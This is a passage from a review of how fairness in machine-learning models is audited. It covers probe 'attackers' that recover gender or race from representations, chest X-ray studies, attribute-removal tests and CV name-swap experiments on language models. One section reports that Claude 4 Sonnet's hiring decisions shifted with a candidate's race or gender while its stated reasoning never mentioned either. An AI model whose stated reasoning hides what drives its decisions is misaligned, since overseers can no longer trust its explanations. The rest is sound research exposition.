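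The calculation also makes the dataset look larger than it is. Shen and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the five runs of each method, sorted the methods into five families and drew 20,000 artificial points from each family. These points add no information about how other methods would behave. The correlation can even change sign when one model is left out. Calculated from the averages in the table, the correlation on tweets is 0.10 for all eight methods but −0.22 without the untreated model.

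There is also a mismatch between the two measures. The attacker compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, while the fairness score compares only people with the same true class. The earlier loan example showed that decisions that reveal nothing about the group can still violate equalized odds. This can happen even when the groups have equal base rates, as they do in the test tweets:

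| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets labelled happy | 90% | 80% |
| Sad tweets labelled happy | 30% | 40% |
| All tweets labelled happy | 60% | 60% |
| Correct labels | 80% | 70% |

Demographic parity holds, but the true positive rates differ by 10 points, and the classifier works less well for dialect B. A study that tests whether leakage predicts such gaps should train its attackers within each class.

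The biographies resemble the perfect-lender case, because a vector that correctly identifies nurses contains some information about gender even if there is no gap among nurses.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about association bias, which is how strongly a language model links words for a group, such as "she", with other words, such as "nurse". Leakage, by contrast, concerns the people who write a text or appear in it.

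Cabello and colleagues imagine a country where southerners use "northern" as an insult, so a sentiment classifier learns to treat the word as negative. Removing that association makes the classifier worse for southerners and doesn't help northerners, who never use the word.

They also measured gender associations in 13 language models in three ways, and checked whether each model's guesses in fill-in-the-blank sentences matched women's answers as closely as men's. RoBERTa-base had one of the stronger associations on one measure but one of the smallest gaps between how closely its guesses matched men's and women's answers. The evidence is thin, because the three association measures often disagreed and the paper gives only the signs of the correlations. The comparison also provides no direct evidence about attackers.

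### Chest X-rays, where leakage and unfairness rise together

Medical imaging has produced the best evidence that leakage and unfairness occur together. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered four diagnostic labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods and many settings. They froze each finished model and trained a logistic regression to predict the attribute from the model's last hidden layer.

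They measured fairness by comparing how often the model missed disease in each group. For the label "no finding", a miss meant wrongly calling a sick patient healthy. For the other labels, it meant failing to detect the disease. The gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation of attacker AUC with fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
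| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are much stronger than those of Shen and colleagues, but each is based on only some of the models. The p-values for these correlations are consistent with about 25 to 35 data points each. The main text also covers only five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute.

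A common cause could explain part of the pattern. Two of the six training methods remove group information adversarially, and this may reduce a model's fairness gap for reasons other than the lower leakage. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can encode demographic information without using it.

They then tested the models on five datasets from elsewhere. A model that was fair in Boston was often unfair in other places. In five of the 16 combinations, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues then asked which model a hospital should choose if it has only its own data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, choosing the model with the least attribute information led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data.

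This favours attacker scores, since the score helped predict something that measuring fairness directly in the original setting did not. But the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. No rank test on 42 results per selection rule could give so small a value. It seems to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, and more resampling would shrink it further.

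Later studies of chest X-rays have given mixed results. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined CheXzero, a leading model for reading chest X-rays. The model encoded much more about patients' demographics than radiologists could read from the images, and its diagnoses were also less equal across groups than the radiologists'. That fits the correlation, but comparing one model with radiologists cannot show that the encoding caused the gaps.

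*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 230,697 X-rays from the same Boston collection. A linear attacker distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Diagnostic AUC differed by 0.071 between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, and removing the linear information about race from the vectors reduced this gap only to 0.070.

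In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) did find an effect. They applied LEACE, the linear method described earlier, to X-rays from a Californian hospital, removing age, sex and race together. The table gives the results for patients under 40. The gap is how much more often a model classified sick patients as healthy when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group. The attacker was a small neural network that predicted age.

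| Image model | Attacker AUC, before | Attacker AUC, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.820 | 0.561 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.853 | 0.692 | 0.136 | 0.101 |

The model that lost more age information also improved more in fairness, consistent with the correlations from Boston. The removal overcorrected for patients aged 80 and over, whose gap in BiomedCLIP went from −0.027 to 0.035. For sex, a high attacker score did not correspond to a large gap. A neural attacker still recovered sex from the RAD-DINO vectors with an AUC of 0.994 after the removal, but the gap between men and women was near zero both before and after. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two models and three training runs.

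The two studies' results may differ because they measured unfairness differently. Kim and colleagues compared diagnostic AUCs, which depend only on how well a model ranks patients within each group, while Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold. A model that gives every young patient a lower risk score than an equally sick older patient can still rank patients equally well within each age group, so the AUC gap is zero. At a fixed threshold, however, it classifies more of the sick young patients as healthy. Removing information about age could correct that shift in scores without changing the AUCs.

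### When removing group information helps

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, trace much of the disagreement to researchers' different goals. Some want equal rates for each group, even if that lowers accuracy. Others want the highest possible accuracy for every group on data like the training data. Still others believe the training data are biased and want a model that works well on data without that bias.

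For anyone who wants the highest accuracy on data like the training data, Jones and colleagues prove that removing group information is futile. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ideally trained model encodes group information only if that information helps predict the diagnosis in the training data.
2. So there is something to remove only if the information helps.
3. If the test patients come from the same population, the information helps with them too.
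4. Removing it therefore discards something useful.

Real networks do not satisfy step 1. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect fluid in the lungs, and an attacker recovered the patient's sex from it with an AUC of 0.98. When most of that information was removed, the attacker's AUC fell to about 0.60 while the network's diagnostic AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, so the network had encoded far more about sex than it needed for the diagnosis.

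Still, the experiments by Jones and colleagues are consistent with their conclusion. They trained 660 models on five collections of X-rays, skin images and eye images. When training and test data came from the same source, adversarial removal left accuracy for both groups about the same or lowered it.

They then biased one group's training data by dropping some patients, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested on unbiased data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the bias affected how the disease looked in the images and the images clearly showed group membership. Where group membership was hard to predict, removal made accuracy much worse for both groups.

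*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) shows why it matters how clearly an image reveals the group. For an image $x$, a diagnosis $y$ and a group $a$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x).$$

Suppose a mark on the skin means an 80% risk of disease in two equally large groups, but doctors have missed half of the cases in one group. The recorded risks are then 80% and 40%. If the image makes the group obvious, a model trained on these records predicts those same risks, copying the doctors' mistake. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model has to predict 60% for everyone with the mark.

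A model can treat groups differently only to the extent that it can tell them apart. The *Primer* tested eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, and the AUC for predicting the group from the image ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. How much harm leakage can cause, and how much of it removal can prevent, therefore varies widely between applications.

### Differences that could reconcile the findings

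The choice of fairness criterion can reverse the result on a single dataset. Parikh and colleagues compared two ways of removing group information. The first makes the two groups' vectors match overall, which is what an ordinary attacker tests, and the second makes them match only among people with the same true outcome. They ran both on seven prediction tasks, after discarding half the positive cases from one group to make the groups' base rates differ more. The table gives the results for three of the tasks, using the strongest of five attackers each time.

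| Task | What training matched | Attacker AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Groups overall | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Groups within each outcome | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Adult income | Nothing | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult income | Groups overall | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult income | Groups within each outcome | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
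| Fluid in the lungs | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Groups overall | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Groups within each outcome | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, matching the groups overall reduced the attacker's score almost to chance and nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap, but the equalized odds gap grew sixfold. The attacker score was therefore a good guide to demographic parity here but a badly misleading one to equalized odds. Vassøy and colleagues compared groups' recommendations overall, which is close to demographic parity. The studies by Shen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues measured error rates among people with the same true outcome, and a low score from an ordinary attacker does not guarantee that those rates are similar across groups.

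Differences between the tasks may explain why the text classifiers and the X-rays disagree. Training that matched the groups overall widened the equalized odds gap in four of the seven tasks but narrowed it in three, including both X-ray tasks. It lowered the task AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 on the Dutch data but barely reduced accuracy on the X-rays. Removing information about sex can take away a shortcut and little else when a network encodes much more of it than the diagnosis requires, but if the attribute is closely related to the outcome, removal also destroys information that the model needs to treat both groups accurately. This would explain why the Boston models with less leakage tended to have smaller gaps.

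The results also depend on whether patterns in the training data hold in the test data. Shen and colleagues trained on tweets in which dialect helped predict mood and tested on tweets in which it did not. A classifier that relied on dialect made more mistakes on the test tweets, and different mistakes for each dialect. Any method that stopped the classifier from relying on dialect would make it fairer, whether or not the vectors still encoded dialect. Yang and colleagues first tested on patients from the same hospital as the training data, where a shortcut that worked in training would still work.

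Parikh and colleagues show how a change of population affects a trained model. They trained a model to match the two groups' vectors overall, using data in which both groups had the same base rate. Its demographic parity gap was 0.02, but rose to 0.19 when they tested the same model on data with very different base rates. A model trained to match the groups' vectors within each outcome kept an equalized odds gap of 0.03 to 0.05.

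Finally, the studies compared different ranges of models. When Vassøy and colleagues varied the strength of one fairness method, recommendation AUC generally fell along with representation AUC, but this relationship did not hold when they compared different methods. Shen and colleagues chose methods that act on different parts of a classifier, including one that is given the protected attribute directly, which none of the six methods in the Boston study was. A developer adjusting one method on one dataset can thus expect the attacker score to be a rough guide to the outputs, but an auditor comparing products from different companies has little reason to expect the same.

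## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

To test whether a model uses the gender information that an attacker recovered, an auditor can change the gender in the input or remove that information from the vectors, then see whether the model's decisions change.

### Changing the name on a CV

Studies of human employers supplied the design. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared CVs that were identical except for the name, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts. The same test on a model has four steps:

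1. Collect real inputs, such as CVs or biographies.
2. Make two versions of each that differ only in a sign of gender, such as the first name in a CV or the pronouns in a biography.
3. Run both versions through the complete system, with the instructions and settings that the live system uses.
4. Count the decisions that change, separately for each direction.

The direction of each change matters because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 CVs lead to an interview only with a man's name and another 60 only with a woman's. The interview rates for men's and women's names are equal, although 120 decisions changed with the name. Some of those changes may be noise, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try or react to any new name. The auditor should therefore also swap each name for another of the same gender and count how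 many decisions change.

For this test, the auditor only has to submit inputs and read the decisions. Because the auditor chooses the names, the test needs no demographic records.

However, the result holds only for the prompts tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 language models, asking for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. Every model released since 2024 showed either no racial gap or a gap of at most 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The hiring experiment described below found gaps several times larger when the prompt described a real company.

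The test also leaves in place any cue that the auditor doesn't edit. If the auditor changes the name on a CV from a woman's to a man's, the CV may still mention a women's football team, and the model could respond to that.

### Flipping one field in a recommender

A recommender that takes only a viewing history as input has no name or gender field to change. If an auditor changes the gender in a user's account, the recommendations stay the same, even if men and women receive very different lists. A meaningful test would have to change the history too, which requires a causal model, as discussed earlier.

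*Selective Post-hoc Bias Mitigation via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Shithy, Stratigi and Stefanidis, 2026) avoids this problem by using a model that receives gender as an input. The model is a logistic regression that predicts whether a MovieLens user will like a film from the user's gender, age and occupation and the film's genres. Flipping only the gender field changed 4.3% of the predictions.

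Shithy and colleagues then replaced every prediction that changed with the prediction for the opposite gender. The other predictions are the same for both genders, so this rule gives everyone the prediction for the opposite gender. The adjusted system is therefore exactly as sensitive to the gender field as before. Shithy and colleagues report that sensitivity fell to 2.3%, but repeating the same test on the rule as they wrote it could not produce that drop.

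Their figures are still useful because they show how often the model predicts a "like" for each group under either gender. The last two rows of the table recombine the published rates.

| Gender entered in the model | "Like" predicted for men | "Like" predicted for women | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own | 80.8% | 88.3% | 7.4 points |
| The opposite one | 85.2% | 84.1% | −1.1 points |
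| "Woman" for everyone | 85.2% | 88.3% | 3.1 points |
| "Man" for everyone | 80.8% | 84.1% | 3.3 points |

The gender field accounts for a little over half of the gap. The remaining gap of roughly three points persists when everyone has the same gender entry, so it must come from age, occupation and the genres of the films that men and women rated. The flip test does not measure this remaining gap. Whether it should count as unfair depends on whether gender influences those features, the causal question discussed under counterfactual fairness. Shithy and colleagues accept that changing one field can produce implausible users, and they treat the flips as a diagnostic, not a realistic simulation.

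The same problem is more severe with medical images. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* considers what it would take to turn a woman's chest X-ray into the one she would have had as a man. The auditor might have to change her torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and the way her disease appears. The result depends on which changes the auditor makes.

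### Removing the attribute from the vectors

An auditor who can't edit the input may be able to edit the vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed such a test for language models. Applied to gender, it works as follows:

1. Confirm that an attacker can recover gender from the vectors.
2. Remove gender with one of the linear methods described earlier, and check with new attackers that it is gone.
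3. Feed the edited vectors to the rest of the model, without retraining it, and compare its decisions with the original ones.
4. Repeat step 3 after removing the same number of random directions from the original vectors.
5. Add each person's gender to the edited vectors as an extra input, retrain the later layers and see whether the model's performance recovers.

Step 4 controls for general damage. Any edit can make a model worse, so if random edits of the same size change its decisions at least as much as the gender edit does, the gender edit's effect is not evidence that the model uses gender. Step 5 checks whether the gender edit also removed much else. If it did, restoring gender alone should not repair the model.

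Testing whether the model uses what it encodes requires more access than an attacker audit, which only reads the vectors. The company must also let the auditor change the vectors and run the model's remaining layers on them.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. The table gives four of their six results. A probe first predicted each property from BERT's vectors. The last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

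| Property | Probe's accuracy | Always naming the largest class | Words, before removal | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

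A probe could easily detect where phrases start, yet removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result alone shows that a model can encode something that its later layers don't need.

The last row shows why the control matters. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

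Newer removal methods make the comparison clearer. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. Mean projection, which removes the directions between class averages, needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered word accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after random removal, and adding the labels back raised it to 96.8%.

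A fairness audit should measure the gap between groups as well as accuracy. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the auditor should check whether the 10-point gap shrinks when gender is removed from the model's representation. The overall approval rate should stay about the same, because an edit that makes the model reject everyone would also close the gap.

A small change is harder to interpret, because the edit may have left some of the attribute in place. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) removed one gender direction from one layer of a model that answers questions about images. The model still called 30% of nurses female, which the paper attributes to gender information in other directions and layers. Adding the direction instead produced more female answers, and a random change of equal size did not reproduce the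 effect of either removing or adding it. Testing both removal and addition strengthens the evidence that the model uses this direction, though there were only 20 images for each occupation.

### When removal damages a fair model

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that the removal test can wrongly indicate that a model uses gender. The classifier that locates gender in the vectors may also pick up task features that correlate with gender. Removing what it found then damages those features, which changes the model's decisions even if the model doesn't use gender.

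Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. A fair model uses only the first number to predict profession. In the training data, most surgeons are men, so the gender classifier gives the first number some weight too and finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing that direction has the following effect:

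| Person | Vector before | Vector after | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | Surgeon | Nurse |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | Surgeon | Surgeon |

The original model treated both surgeons alike, and the edit made it unfair to the man. An auditor who saw only that the predictions had changed would wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender.

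Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the gender features alone identify everyone's gender perfectly. They also trained "clean" models on data in which the attribute had only one value, so the models could not have learned to use it. Removing the attribute should therefore not have changed their predictions. But when the attribute and the task were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated linear removal eventually reduced accuracy to chance on a language inference task and to below 60% on two sets of tweets, where chance is 50%.

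Comparing against random directions doesn't resolve this objection, because removing a random direction is unlikely to affect the task features as much as removing the direction a gender classifier uses. Newer removal methods don't fully avoid the problem either. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women in the data are surgeons, the direction between the men's and women's average representations also partly reflects profession.

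A better approach is to find the gender direction in data where gender and the task are unrelated, such as data with equal numbers of men and women among both surgeons and nurses. Pairs of texts that differ only in a name meet this condition by design.

The auditor can also use the clean model as a control. If removing gender changes 8% of the live model's decisions and only 1% of the clean model's, the live model probably uses gender. If the clean model's figure is 7%, the test provides almost no evidence that it does. Using this control requires the training data, or data similar enough to train a comparable model.

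Kumar and colleagues propose another test that leaves the vectors alone. It measures accuracy on people who don't fit the correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses:

$$\psi = \left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the audited model}}{\text{accuracy of a clean model}}\,\right|.$$

If the audited model is correct for 72% of these people and a clean model is correct for 90%, the score is 0.2. A model that ignores gender should score close to zero.

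The removal also needs to be checked. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit on completeness (how fully it removes the target) and selectivity (how well it preserves everything else). The paper combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall, so an edit that changes nothing can't score well on selectivity alone.

### An experiment on hiring decisions

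Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, combined input changes with edits to internal vectors. They gave 111 real information technology CVs names that signalled race and gender, then asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With a simple prompt, four openly available models showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The racial gaps all favoured Black over White candidates,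 and the smaller gender gaps favoured women.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's stated reasoning never mentioned either.

To edit the vectors, they used a separate set of artificial prompts to find the direction $u$ that separated the two groups' averages, after scaling. They then set every vector's position along that direction to the midpoint $b$:

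$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

For example, if prompts about White candidates average 4 along the direction and prompts about Black candidates average 2, every vector's value along that direction is set to 3. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in every layer of the four open models. The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all.

Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on a cue it was not built from. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap too. College can signal other things, such as prestige, but an edit that targets race would be less likely to remove a preference based on those.

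An attacker score could not have shown any of this. Karvonen and Marks did not train an attacker, but one could presumably have recovered race with both the simple and the realistic prompts, since the names were in the CVs in both cases. The gap still grew more than fivefold in one model. An attacker score also can't show which group the model favours, because it measures only how well race can be predicted.

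The main weakness is that the principal experiments don't compare the edit with edits along random directions. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation for the results, because the average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, 1.1 points for a third and 3.7 for the fourth.

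*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes that control. Removing a race direction from Qwen3-8B's internal vectors lowered the paper's measure of race-related recommendations by up to 0.128. But the largest reductions came from subtracting five times the amount needed to delete the direction. This pushes the vectors well past neutral, so the result is better evidence that the direction can influence the output than that the model was relying on it.

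### Tests on chest X-rays

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) show in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* how little we may learn about a diagnostic model from an attacker's score. They trained attackers to predict race from the last layer of each of four networks, using X-rays from a Californian hospital.

| Network | AUC, White patients | AUC, Asian patients | AUC, Black patients |
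|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to diagnose all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to diagnose White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Each AUC measures how well the attacker separated one group from the other two. The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet race was as easy to recover from its representations as from the diagnostic network's. An auditor can add such a network as a baseline. If race is no easier to recover from the audited model than from the baseline, the audited model's training probably did not make race easier to recover.

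Glocker and colleagues then tried three tests of whether the diagnostic model used race or sex. In one, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. In the original data, the model wrongly classified 23% of sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 20% of sick White patients. After resampling, the rate was 20% for both, so differences between the patients probably explained that gap. But for fluid around the lungs, the model still detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. This test needs only the model's outputs and detailed patient records, but it can't correct for diagnoses that doctors recorded wrongly.

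Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It diagnosed disease no better than the original network, which suggests that race and sex added nothing useful. But they acknowledge that a model which had already inferred race from the images wouldn't benefit from the labels either.

Finally, Glocker and colleagues looked at the directions in which the vectors varied most and checked whether those that separated sick from healthy patients also separated the groups. They found no clear pattern for race or sex. In statistical tests, however, the model's scores for fluid differed between Black and White patients, even in the balanced sample. A model can also use a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly, which this inspection would miss. They report no strong evidence that the model used race, but they don't rule it out.

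Kim and colleagues applied a removal test to 24 patient attributes. A linear attacker recovered sex with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it had the largest effect, lowering the diagnostic AUC by 0.018. How well the attacker recovered an attribute was therefore a poor guide to how much removing it affected diagnosis.

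Unlike Elazar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues retrained the diagnostic classifier after each removal. Their result shows that a classifier can diagnose equally well without linear information about sex, but the original classifier might still have used that information. A non-linear attacker still recovered sex from the edited vectors with an AUC of 0.97.

### Auditing without internal access

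An outside auditor who can't see or edit the vectors can still measure whether a model works equally well for different groups. The main burden is the number of queries, which Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed a way to reduce in *Audit Me If You Can*. The auditor starts with texts whose groups and correct answers are known, and wants to know how much the model's AUC differs between two groups.

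1. Send the model a small, varied sample of the texts and record its scores.
2. Train two stand-in models that both reproduce those scores closely. Train one to have the largest possible gap between the groups and the other to have the smallest.
3. Find the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and send those to the real model.
4. Repeat until the two gaps are close together, then report their midpoint.

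On a hate speech detector, this method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. On GPT-4.1-mini, which was identifying people's professions from biographies, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748.

The savings are less impressive for small gaps. Hartmann and colleagues deliberately gave the hate speech detector a large gap of about 0.14. The gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The limits also depend on the stand-ins being able to imitate the real model. In addition, an AUC gap can miss a model that gives one group systematically lower scores, as in the X-ray comparison above.

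Output audits like this one can show that a model serves one group worse, but not whether it does so by using the protected attribute. The table matches each claim a company might make about gender with a test that could support it.

| Claim | Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't easily infer gender from the vectors | The strongest of several kinds of attacker, on people new to the model | Vectors and gender labels |
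| No decision based only on the vectors can have a demographic parity gap above a stated limit | A certified limit, as in FARE | Vectors built to allow a certificate, and gender labels |
| The model's decisions satisfy demographic parity | Compare the rates of each decision for men and women | Decisions and gender labels |
| The model's decisions satisfy equalized odds | Compare those rates among people with the same true outcome | Decisions, gender labels and true outcomes |
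| The recommendations satisfy recommendation parity | Compare men's and women's lists, using several measures and classifiers trained on the lists | Lists and gender labels |
| The model does not respond to names or pronouns | Change them and compare decisions, with same-gender swaps as a control | Permission to submit edited inputs |
| The model does not use the gender it encodes | Remove gender from the vectors and compare decisions, with random directions and a clean model as controls | Permission to edit vectors and run later layers, gender labels, and data to train a clean model |
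| The model is counterfactually fair | Change gender and everything it influences, then compare results for the same person | A causal model that data alone can't confirm, and permission to run the system on the recomputed inputs |
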